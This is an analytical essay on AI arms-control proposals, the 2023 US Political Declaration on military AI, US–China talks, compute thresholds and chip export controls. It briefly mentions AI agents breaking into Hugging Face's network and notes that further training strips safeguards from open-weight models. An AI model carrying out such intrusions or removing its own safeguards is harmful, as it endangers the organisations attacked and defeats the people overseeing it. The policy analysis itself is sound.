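Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney made the general case for confidence-building measures in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argued that governments cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until armed forces have fought with it. For instance, governments have no settled custom on how seriously to treat the sinking of an uncrewed ship. They could learn some of this through talks before a crisis. But Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney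 thought the Cold War measures would probably fail unless governments adapted them to present conditions.

On 12 January 2021, eight days before Joe Biden became president, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) put the idea to the incoming administration in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*. The same day, CNAS published Horowitz and Scharre's report on AI and international stability. The second half of the report lists many possible measures and the disadvantages of each. Horowitz and Scharre offered them for discussion and did not advocate any of them.

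Several of the measures involved communication. A government could promote norms by publishing principles for its own military AI, although these would seem insincere if it used AI for repression at home. Track II dialogues, in which experts from rival states meet without representing their governments, carry little risk because they commit nobody to anything, but this also limits what they can achieve. Officers could talk directly about a drone that one side was about to send into a disputed area, but such talks matter most when trust is low, which also makes them hardest to hold.

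A written code of conduct could include any of the other measures. Horowitz and Scharre feared that disputes over details might lead countries to start competing codes, as had arguably happened with rules for cyberspace. A country that held back its military AI because of the code would also be exposed if others cheated, and Horowitz and Scharre thought democracies were more likely to comply.

Horowitz and Scharre's proposals on testing had a different drawback. Governments could stress the importance of testing in public, publish their procedures or agree on common standards, which would reduce the fear that rivals were testing too little. If these measures worked, however, a rival's weapons would become more reliable and therefore more effective. Each government would have to decide whether it had more to fear from an enemy drone that works or from one that might attack the wrong ship,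 a question Horowitz and Scharre left open. They also suggested joint civilian research on AI safety, modeled on the American–Soviet space mission of 1975, but the results might also help a rival's armed forces.

The most ambitious proposal was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near foreign forces, and could include notice of deployments and a hotline. Foreign officers could check compliance with many of the rules without seeing a drone's code, by watching whether it keeps its distance, for example. Even without an agreement, a country could announce that its autonomous ships would fire only if fired upon. If every country did the same, no such ship would shoot first as long as its sensors worked. But a ship that mistook a flare for a missile would open fire, and the other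 ship would shoot back.

Horowitz and Scharre cited submarine warfare as an example of how rules of this kind can collapse. Older laws of naval warfare required attackers to provide for the safety of a ship's crew. A submarine that surfaced to do so became an easy target, and in the First World War the rules gave way to unrestricted attacks.

Countries could also mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. But a country might gain by lying about how autonomous its drone was, and even an honest signal could mislead, since operators have sometimes misunderstood their own machines. Another option is to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, but the most dangerous areas are often disputed, and a government might fear that keeping its systems out would weaken its claim.

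In the final two measures, states could promise to keep humans in control of every nuclear launch decision and not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft. A country that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might want automatic retaliation, and so refuse the first promise or make it and cheat. Horowitz and Scharre thought cheating would do little damage because most states would sign only if they already meant to keep humans in control, which also means the promise might change little.

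### What the declaration included

The United States issued the Political Declaration in February 2023, at a summit in The Hague. According to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023), Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins invited all states to join. The first version listed twelve practices, and the November revision listed ten measures. The table compares both versions with the main proposals of 2021.

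| Proposal in 2021 | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Norms or a code of conduct | Yes, non-binding | Yes, non-binding |
| Public commitment to testing | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about testing procedures | No specific duty | "Appropriate information" on implementation |
| Common testing standards | No | No |
| Talks between armed forces | Planned among endorsing states | Promised among endorsing states |
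| Track II talks | No | No |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | No | No |
| Markings on autonomous systems | No | No |
| Off-limits areas | No | No |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes, in broader terms | No |
| No uncrewed nuclear launch platforms | No | No |

Almost all the proposed measures that the declaration kept are ones a government can take alone, such as training its officers, reviewing its weapons and testing its software, whether or not China does the same. The declaration omitted the proposed incidents agreement, markings and off-limits areas, which would have helped a rival know what to expect from a particular machine.

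The Declaration also differs from a traditional CBM because its November text requires development methods and data sources to be transparent to a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that this gives outsiders no right to examine them. An American auditor could inspect an American targeting program, but a Chinese officer would learn only what the US government chose to publish about it.

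The declaration's February version asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes this clause broader than the 2021 proposal on launch decisions, since it could cover the analysis of early-warning data. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* described the clause as a central proposal of the declaration, but the November version omitted it.

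Steene and Jenks comment on the revised text paragraph by paragraph but do not explain the omission. One possible reason is that the clause mattered to only a few governments and made the text harder for others to sign. Austria, for example, supports a treaty banning nuclear weapons and might have hesitated to endorse advice on managing their use. It later agreed to help chair one of the declaration's working groups. The United States also had less need of the clause because it had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022.

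A smaller revision broadened the legal language. The February version of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) required the use of AI in armed conflict to comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The November preamble required all military use of AI to comply with applicable international law.

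### How much of it was Horowitz's

Horowitz was running the Pentagon's office for emerging military technologies at the time, so he was well placed to shape the declaration, and his later claim that an earlier article helped inspire it is credible. That doesn't mean he wrote the text, and Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons who helped develop the declaration, credits civilians and officers at the Defense and State Departments, as well as allies and partners.

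Much of the declaration's wording appears to come from the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. Those principles call for "explicit, well-defined uses", for testing across a system's whole life cycle, and for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. All three phrases reappear in the declaration with little change. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the same principles, and the measures on appropriate care and auditable methods also resemble them closely, which brings the total to six of the declaration's ten measures.

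Steene and Jenks cite Directive 3000.09 as an example of the senior oversight that another measure requires. Scharre had led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, so his government work may have affected the declaration as much as his research at CNAS did. The declaration most clearly follows the CBM proposals in its format, a non-binding statement that many governments can join. Horowitz and Scharre had written that a code of conduct among like-minded countries would still have some value if the major powers could not agree.

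### Who signed, and whether it matters

No state had publicly endorsed the declaration by October 2023, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2023). On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements, and Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* soon reported 47. The total had reached 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted delegates from 60 countries to plan three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Horowitz's 2026 article puts the total at 60, so growth slowed sharply after the first few weeks.

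China did not join the declaration, and India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia are also absent from the endorsing states that the U.S. State Department (2023) listed that November. China had endorsed a separate "call to action" at the February summit, along with more than fifty other governments, which encouraged states to develop their own principles for military AI and to keep talking. Russia was not invited to the summit, and India and Israel did not endorse the call. China was evidently willing to sign a general statement on military AI but not Washington's more detailed one.

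Michael Klare objected in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* that any state could endorse the declaration and then violate it "with impunity". An official of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the declaration an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. Most states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons wanted a binding agreement, but the talks operate by consensus and the United States was among the states opposed.

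An unenforced promise can still work in an assurance game, where a state will test its weapons properly as long as it expects its rivals to do the same. Liberia and Malawi endorsed the declaration early, and governments with small defence ministries could also use it as a template for their first rules on military AI.

The objection is much stronger for states that expect to gain by breaking the rules, which may include the more vulnerable nuclear powers. Horowitz argues in his 2026 article that a nuclear power confident of surviving a first strike has little reason to take dangerous risks with AI, while a more vulnerable one, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate its response. The governments most willing to promise restraint are therefore probably the ones that were already least likely to take such risks.

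Even a treaty would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to find out what a weapon's software does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin acknowledges that international agreements on AI are hard to verify and recommends that states also limit themselves. A weapon that an endorsing state delayed, changed or cancelled because of the declaration would be better evidence of its success than the number of signatures.

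### From armed forces to AI laboratories

The declaration's demand for well-defined uses is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. In August 2023 Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a workshop about such models that OpenAI had organised with a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The co-authors included Michael Depp and Bill Drexel of CNAS, two CSET researchers, and staff of Anthropic and Microsoft. Since companies build most of these models, the workshop considered what laboratories as well as governments could do. It identified six kinds of measure:

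- **Crisis hotlines** would let governments ask whether a person or an AI system was responsible for a hostile act. They work only if someone answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the US defense secretary.
- **Incident sharing** would let laboratories warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models. Participants could not settle what should count as an incident, or how to protect trade secrets and users' privacy.
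- **Transparency reports and system cards** describe a model's uses, limits and test results. Outsiders often cannot check them, and a rival state might exaggerate or hide what its model can do.
- **Content provenance and watermarks** help people recognise AI-generated material, such as the faked 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to order his troops to surrender. Simple image compression can remove some watermarks.
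- **Joint red teaming and table-top exercises** would let participants look for a model's dangerous abilities together and rehearse a crisis. Where trust is low, even a simulation can be hard to arrange.
- **Sharing datasets and evaluations** would help smaller laboratories teach their models to refuse dangerous requests. Arms-export law restricts some of the relevant information, and refusals cover only dangers that someone has already identified.

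Shoker and colleagues were more optimistic than Horowitz and Scharre about sharing safety research. They pointed out that a model's performance can improve without its becoming safer, and inferred that laboratories could cooperate on safety without giving away the methods that make their models more capable. This is plausible for refusals, since learning how to stop a chatbot from explaining bomb-making doesn't make it better at other tasks. It is less plausible for weapons, because a weapon that makes fewer errors is both safer and more useful militarily. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that it was still technically unclear how states could share methods that improved safety without improving capabilities.

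Governments ran most Cold War confidence-building measures by themselves, but an article in Lawfare argued that measures for military AI also needed to involve the leading laboratories, academics and civil society. Although companies can publish test results without waiting for a treaty, they cannot speak for a government during a military crisis.

### Talks and agreements with China

The United States and China had the most to gain from the measures that the declaration left out. There was some interest in China. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, publicly recommended confidence-building measures between the two countries, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 naval agreement as an example. Brookings and Tsinghua University have also held Track II talks on AI. Participants in such talks can test an idea without committing their governments, and may later take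 it into office. This influence is hard to document because officials rarely say which ideas they took from private conversations.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a principle that had been dropped from the Political Declaration a year earlier. Horowitz counts China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as having said that they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Neither Washington nor Beijing can verify the other's promise. The 2024 statement was still new information about China's position, even if it changed nothing in either country's launch procedures. In 2021 NSCAI had reported that Chinese participants in unofficial talks hesitated to say that their government would make such a commitment.

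On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. The channel resembles the 1963 hotline and the incident sharing discussed at the Berkeley workshop.

If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July entered a Chinese company's network, Washington could use such a channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing would have reason to doubt the message, because a government that had ordered the attack might say the same. Horowitz notes in his 2026 article that it is difficult to show that an event involving software was an accident. Records of the agents' instructions and actions would make the message more convincing, but they would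 also reveal how an American company's most capable models work.

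## Computing power as the input that governments can control

Agreements on military AI are hard to verify, largely because software is easy to hide and copy. Chips are harder to hide than software, and far harder to copy. From 2020, researchers at Georgetown's CSET argued that this gave the United States leverage over its rivals' AI, above all China's. In 2023 Paul Scharre, Tim Fist and others applied much the same reasoning to American companies.

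### The AI triad

In CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, summarized the technology for policymakers by writing that machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". He called data, algorithms and compute the AI triad, and used GPT-3 as an example. OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm to predict the next word, with 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Then they ran it for days on high-performance computers.

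Buchanan acknowledged that computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, but he was more interested in what the division meant for policy. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs, he complained that officials paid attention to data and algorithms, where China did well, and treated compute as a boring commodity. He thought compute was "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

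Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) later explained in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why compute is easier to govern than the other two inputs. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect another user, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. A published algorithm, by contrast, can spread at almost no cost. The US government, for example, tried to restrict RSA encryption in the 1970s and failed. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, but they cannot do the same with a researcher's talent. A few firms also dominate the main steps in making AI chips, so a government can apply its rules at a few points. The paper has 19 authors, several of them at OpenAI, who differed widely on which rules would be desirable.

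Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued in CSET's *AI Chips* that general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for controls, leaving hardware as the target. In *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020), Khan found that factories able to make leading AI chips had only 8.5 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity. American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms controlled essentially all of these factories, and American, Dutch and Japanese firms dominated the market for the equipment they used. Khan also wrote a paper on China's dependence on democracies for advanced chips, which CSET published with Brookings.

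Khan estimated that chips made with leading technology were at least 10 times as cost-effective over three years as similar chips made with old technology. Designs specialised for AI cut the cost of training by a further factor of 10 to 1,000. A country without the best chips could therefore still train models, but would pay much more for each one.

### Counting the operations

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which makes six in all:

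training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, give GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). One petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. A standard laptop would need several thousand years to train GPT-3. Training compute can be estimated from the number of parameters and the amount of data. This is useful to a regulator because a developer chooses both before training starts.

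A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size Anderljung and colleagues suggested as a possible threshold, is about 300 times larger. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips in a large run spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they average 40 percent of the peak. With 25,000 of them, the run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (25,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 117 days.

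Such a project would be hard to hide in an office. Sastry and colleagues cite a power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for a computer with eight H100s, so 25,000 chips would need about 32 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. Tens of thousands of American households use that much power. The owner would need building permits and an agreement with a power company. According to *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), the run would have cost about $155 million in 2024.

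Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether the computers inside are training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. To find out, a government needs reports from the data centre's owner, which raises problems of privacy and trade secrets. The US government can require such reports from American companies, but not from Chinese ones.

### The forecast of a slowdown

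Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, also at CSET, doubted that compute would keep driving progress as it had. When their paper came out in January 2022, the compute used for the largest models had been doubling every 3.4 months for about a decade. They calculated that, at that rate, by June 2026 training a single model would cost more than annual US GDP. Even if the compute a dollar could buy doubled every two years, costs would reach that level less than a year later.

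Money was only one of the obstacles. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. If the trend continued until the end of 2025, one model would need every such chip in the cloud for three years. Large models also no longer fit on one chip, so developers have to split them across several, which lose time passing results to one another. Lohn and Musser concluded that policymakers should focus more on training and attracting researchers than on outspending rivals on compute. They cited AlphaFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins that took a few weeks to train on 16 specialised processors, as evidence that progress did not always need record amounts of compute.

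Lohn and Musser were right that the old rate of growth in compute could not last. By 2024 Scharre put the doubling time for large models at about seven months, which still meant more than a tenfold increase every two years. They had guessed that a GPT-4 one hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. The GPT-4 that OpenAI released fourteen months later took a little over half as much compute, by outside estimates, and Sam Altman put its cost at $100 million. Lohn and Musser's cost estimate was therefore reasonable, and a private company was willing to spend on that scale.

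*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that helps explain why training compute kept growing. About 40 percent of the growth came from using more chips, about 33 percent from longer training runs, and the remaining 27 percent from better chips. A rich company can buy more chips and run them for longer without waiting for a technical advance.

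CSET remained sceptical. In announcing its event *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, it drew on a survey of more than 400 AI researchers and warned that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were". It said talent was probably a bigger constraint for most researchers. This is a good argument against making compute the centre of all AI policy, but it matters less for a rule on frontier models, because such a rule would apply to a handful of companies that spend far more on compute than the typical researcher in such a survey.

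### From denying chips to supervising their use

The US government first used this leverage on a large scale in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. To deny chips to a rival, a government has to know where they are going. Supervising companies at home is a different task, because those companies have bought their chips legally and the government has to find out how they are using them.

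Scharre's *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* was the lead essay of Foreign Policy's summer 2023 issue, published on 19 June. He wrote that the leading models were not safe and that "no one knows how to reliably make them safe". Until recently AI had spread quickly, often as free software. Large models had changed this, because only big technology companies could afford the hardware to train them. Scharre thought the global balance of power would depend on whether AI stayed with a few owners, as nuclear weapons had, or spread as widely as smartphones.

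The concentration Scharre described creates a problem of private power, but it also makes regulation more practical. An agency can track five companies with enormous data centres much more easily than thousands of programmers with laptops. That December, Iyengar (2023) wrote in the same magazine that many of Scharre's predictions and prescriptions had come to pass, citing new regulatory efforts in several countries. Governments had many other advisers by then, so the match between his advice and their actions is weak evidence that he influenced them.

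*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, had closer ties to CNAS than its long list of institutions might suggest. Fist and Markus Anderljung of GovAI both listed CNAS as an affiliation, and Scharre and Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, were among those thanked for comments. The co-authors also included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a former NSCAI commissioner, and Kevin Wolf, a lawyer at Akin Gump who had been assistant secretary of commerce for export administration from 2010 to 2017. Contributions ranged from writing and research to taking part in a workshop, and the paper does not attribute particular passages to Fist or Wolf.

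Anderljung and colleagues based their case for regulation on three problems. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect, safeguards may fail once the public can use it, and the model may spread beyond anyone's control. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and some means of enforcement. They gave compute a modest role, as a first way to identify which models to examine.

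A licensing rule for frontier models would resemble export controls on chips, since both use a technical threshold to decide who needs permission. But the chip threshold depends on the performance of the hardware, while the model threshold would depend on the total number of operations in a training run. A company could exceed the model threshold with chips that fall below the export threshold, if it used enough of them for long enough.

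Fist was working on both problems. CNAS's *Sharper* (2023), a July round-up on AI safety, included the regulation paper, Scharre's essay and an article in which Fist, Jordan Schneider and Lennart Heim called for a programme of chip inspections to stop Chinese firms from evading the controls. The think tanks' interest in compute predated ChatGPT. CSET had made the case for hardware controls in 2020, and CNAS had chosen compute governance as a line of work in August 2022. In the spring and summer of 2023, researchers added proposals to use compute to supervise civilian developers in the United States.

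### Rules built into the chip

An export licence can prevent a sale, but it gives officials little control over a chip that has already left the country. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS in January 2024, Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers proposed putting security features on the chips themselves. They called export controls "lackluster as a stand-alone solution" because controls broad enough to work would hurt American firms and encourage chipmakers to do without American technology. According to the report, on-chip security features could reduce the risks from powerful AI while protecting users' privacy.

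Knight (2024), in the Wired article *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, described one version, in which a chip would need a licence that a government or international regulator periodically renewed. If the owner broke the rules, the regulator could refuse to renew it, and the chip could no longer be used for training. Fist suggested that a company might also have to show that its model had passed a safety evaluation before deploying it. The mechanism could serve both purposes of compute governance, by letting foreign customers buy chips under conditions and by enforcing training rules at home.

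It would also give great power to whoever issued the licences. A government could switch off an ally's data centre during a trade dispute, and a thief who stole the means of issuing licences could shut down data centres too. The chip's owner, who has physical access to it, can take it apart to look for a way round the lock. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to prevent tampering during design and manufacture. They found that no single technique gave enough protection and recommended several layers of defence.

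Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, proposed adding a separate processor that could make verifiable claims about what an AI chip had done and what it would do. They thought it would be most useful in international governance. If it worked, two governments could check each other's training runs without inspecting each other's software, which would remove one of the main obstacles to agreements on AI. However, a rule requiring such a design in all new chips would take years to have much effect, because many older chips would stay in use in data centres for some time, even with the three-year working life that Lohn and Musser assumed.

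### What weakens a compute threshold

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Scharre used an estimate that the efficiency of language-model algorithms doubles every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given model falls about sevenfold in two years. A developer in 2026 could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024 with about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below a threshold of 10²⁶. Chips were also becoming cheaper, so Scharre projected that the cost of training an equivalent model would fall from $155 million in 2024 to about $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028.

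Chinese models have since given the projection some support. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the formula takes the smaller number. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. Scharre's rate implies a saving of slightly less than sixfold over that period. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the newer GPT-4o. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used 32 billion parameters per token and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both training runs would have had to be at least 30 times larger to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

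Developers might also avoid detection by splitting a training run across many sites. Ten sites with 2,500 H100s each would draw only about 3 megawatts apiece. But chips training one model must exchange results constantly, and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, some 1,700 times less than 10²⁶. In May 2025 it similarly trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because separate machines can generate the practice answers mostly by themselves.

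Even a training run spread across many sites needs thousands of chips. If a government could no longer find them from the air, it could still look for them in the records of manufacturers and cloud companies. Chip rental by customers abroad is a larger gap in government control. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* noted that no controls at the time stopped Chinese firms from training models on cloud services inside or outside China.

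A threshold on training compute also leaves out the compute used to run the model afterwards. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Working through the problem in 100,000 tokens first takes about 100 times as much compute and may give a considerably better answer, but the model's training compute stays the same. Developers can also run many copies of a model and choose the best answer.

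OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made long reasoning a standard feature of leading models. DeepSeek reported a year later that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 had cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million to train V3 itself. A regulator who looked only at total training compute would hardly have noticed the difference between the two models.

This development weakens a training threshold more than it weakens control of chips. Generating long answers also requires chips, and a company or country with more chips can run more copies of a model. Sastry and colleagues had already reported estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80 to 90 percent of AI computing went to running models rather than training them.

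Open-weight models are the hardest case for compute controls. Their developers publish the parameters, as with V3 and Kimi K2, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter a copy. Sastry and colleagues thought that a few dozen chips might be enough to run a single copy of a large model, so chip controls could limit a mass service but would do little to stop one determined poisoner. Safeguards inside the model would not stop him either, because further training can remove them. Scharre cited an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 that took 19 hours to train. A compute rule can therefore help mainly before the parameters are published, for instance by requiring an assessment.

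### Moving the threshold

Defenders of compute governance had foreseen most of these problems. Sastry and colleagues listed efficiency gains, small but dangerous models and evasion among the limits of the approach, and recommended that governments periodically revise the list of controlled technologies. They also wanted governments to leave small-scale computing unregulated. A regulator can change a compute threshold more easily than a definition of dangerous abilities, because the threshold is a number.

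Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP turned out to help people make biological weapons, Scharre thought the threshold might have to fall as algorithms improved. If the aim was to watch only the most advanced models, it might have to rise with the frontier. Leaving it at 10²⁶ could also make sense. Scharre expected frontier models to reach 10²⁸ FLOP by the late 2020s, and developers would then need about five years of better algorithms to match those models with only 10²⁶. Until then, a fixed threshold would still cover models that capable.

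Lowering the threshold is the most difficult of these choices. At Scharre's rates, it would have to drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in a little under five years to keep covering the same abilities. Chips would also be cheaper by then, so a run of that size would cost only about $330,000, which universities and thousands of ordinary companies could afford. The rule would no longer apply only to a handful of giant companies, so supervision would cost much more and intrude much more on harmless research.

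Scharre accepted that a model's abilities, not its training compute, could make it dangerous, but he regarded the threshold as a useful trigger for closer scrutiny. A company whose model exceeded it would have to provide information, and officials could then judge the model by its test results. This is a sound defence of requiring companies to report, but a weaker one of requiring them to get a licence, because having to wait for permission hurts a company even if its model proves harmless.

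He also conceded that limits on compute would "slow, but not halt" the spread of powerful AI. If algorithmic advances remained widely available, he expected developers without the best chips to reach any given level of ability only two to three years after the leaders. He therefore wanted controls on some trained models as well as on chips. By late 2025 Buchanan had reached a similar view, arguing that leadership in compute gives the United States time but not safety, according to the introduction to *Ben Buchanan on AI*, his interview with Jordan Schneider.

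## The October 2022 chip export controls and the analysis around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, released its chip rule on 7 October 2022. Six days later Kendler (2022), the assistant secretary for export administration, told a public briefing that companies had already sent in more than 100 questions. Analysts at CSIS and CNAS soon published their own explanations. These came after the rule, so only earlier advice could have shaped it.

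### Advice before the rule

In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI said the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, and advised Washington to work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. At CSET, Saif Khan had shown how few countries made the necessary equipment. Other CSET researchers reported in 2022 that almost all the AI chips in Chinese military purchase records were American designs. By October 2022, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had moved from CSET to the White House.

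The rule went further than the commission's goal of a two-generation lead. Gregory Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS, described such a lead as the traditional American policy, so the commission had largely endorsed what the government was already trying to do. In September 2022, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, national security adviser Jake Sullivan called instead for "as large a lead as possible". The older policy allowed Chinese factories to improve as long as American and allied ones improved as fast. The new rule tried to stop a Chinese factory from making chips it had already learned to make.

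The earlier studies had identified the machines and chips that China could not replace, so they help explain which products BIS chose, but they explain less about why the administration gave up the two-generation goal.

### Allen's four layers

Allen published his essay four days after the rule. He was answering critics who had seen only part of the policy, because the first news of it, on 1 September, concerned restrictions on Nvidia and AMD, the main American designers of AI chips. The critics argued that Chinese chip designers had lacked customers, and that Washington was about to give them some by driving Nvidia out of the Chinese market. Allen accepted this reasoning for a ban on chip sales alone, but replied that the full rule had four layers, each of which closed a workaround left open by the one before.

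The first layer covered the chips, which sellers needed a licence to export, and BIS told them to expect a refusal. The rule also covered foreign-made chips that depended on American technology, so a Taiwanese or Korean competitor could not take Nvidia's place. Chinese customers would also find it hard to leave Nvidia. Allen cited an estimate that Nvidia made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Most AI programmers relied on its CUDA software, which they would have to replace along with the hardware.

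A Chinese company might then design its own chip. Engineers use specialised software to lay out the tens of billions of transistors on a modern chip, and three companies based in the United States dominated the market for this software. Because China could use old or pirated copies, BIS added a second barrier. Any factory in the world that made an advanced AI chip for a Chinese designer would risk losing its supply of American equipment.

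The third layer deprived factories inside China of manufacturing equipment. For processors, the limit was roughly the 16-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). Intel had begun mass production at 14 nanometres in 2014. SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, reached that stage only in 2022, and the rule barred even older machines from its 14-nanometre plant. Chipmaking equipment needs spare parts and regular visits from the supplier's engineers, so a factory could lose production even if it already owned the machines. Allen noted, however, that China had been buying far more equipment than it needed because it expected such a rule.

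China's last way around the controls was to make its own chipmaking machines. The fourth layer restricted the American components those machines would need. Allen thought the American advantage would last longest here, because a Chinese toolmaker would have to reproduce about seventy years of industrial development.

### How the chip test worked

Under the 2022 test, a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions. One was a link to other chips that carried 600 gigabytes a second or more, as Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) set out for exporters. The other was a computing score of at least 4,800. To find the score, BIS multiplied the trillions of operations a chip could perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

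312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 could also perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 624 × 8 gives the same result, so a manufacturer could not avoid the controls by rating the chip at a different precision. Allen gave the limit as 300 trillion operations a second, which is equivalent for 16-bit operations because 300 × 16 = 4,800. The A100's link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the chip met both conditions.

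Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had the same computing score as the A100 but a link of only 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 did not meet the second condition, so it needed no licence. The slower link had a limited effect on training speed. If a training step takes 100 milliseconds on A100s, 80 of them for calculation and 20 for exchanging results, then at two-thirds of the link speed the exchange takes 30 milliseconds and the whole step takes 110. Training therefore takes 10 percent longer. Engineers can reduce this delay by letting the chips calculate while they exchange data.

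The weakness was clearer with the H800, a version of the newer H100 with slower links. Its computing score was 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit, but it was still legal to sell. BIS had a sensible reason for the link condition. As Allen explained in his CSIS essay, it wanted to control chips that work together in data centres without restricting the powerful chips in game consoles. But Nvidia could easily avoid the controls by reducing its chips' link speed.

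In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also introduced performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, the revised rule covered smaller chips in these ranges:

- a score of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92
- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
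- a score of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

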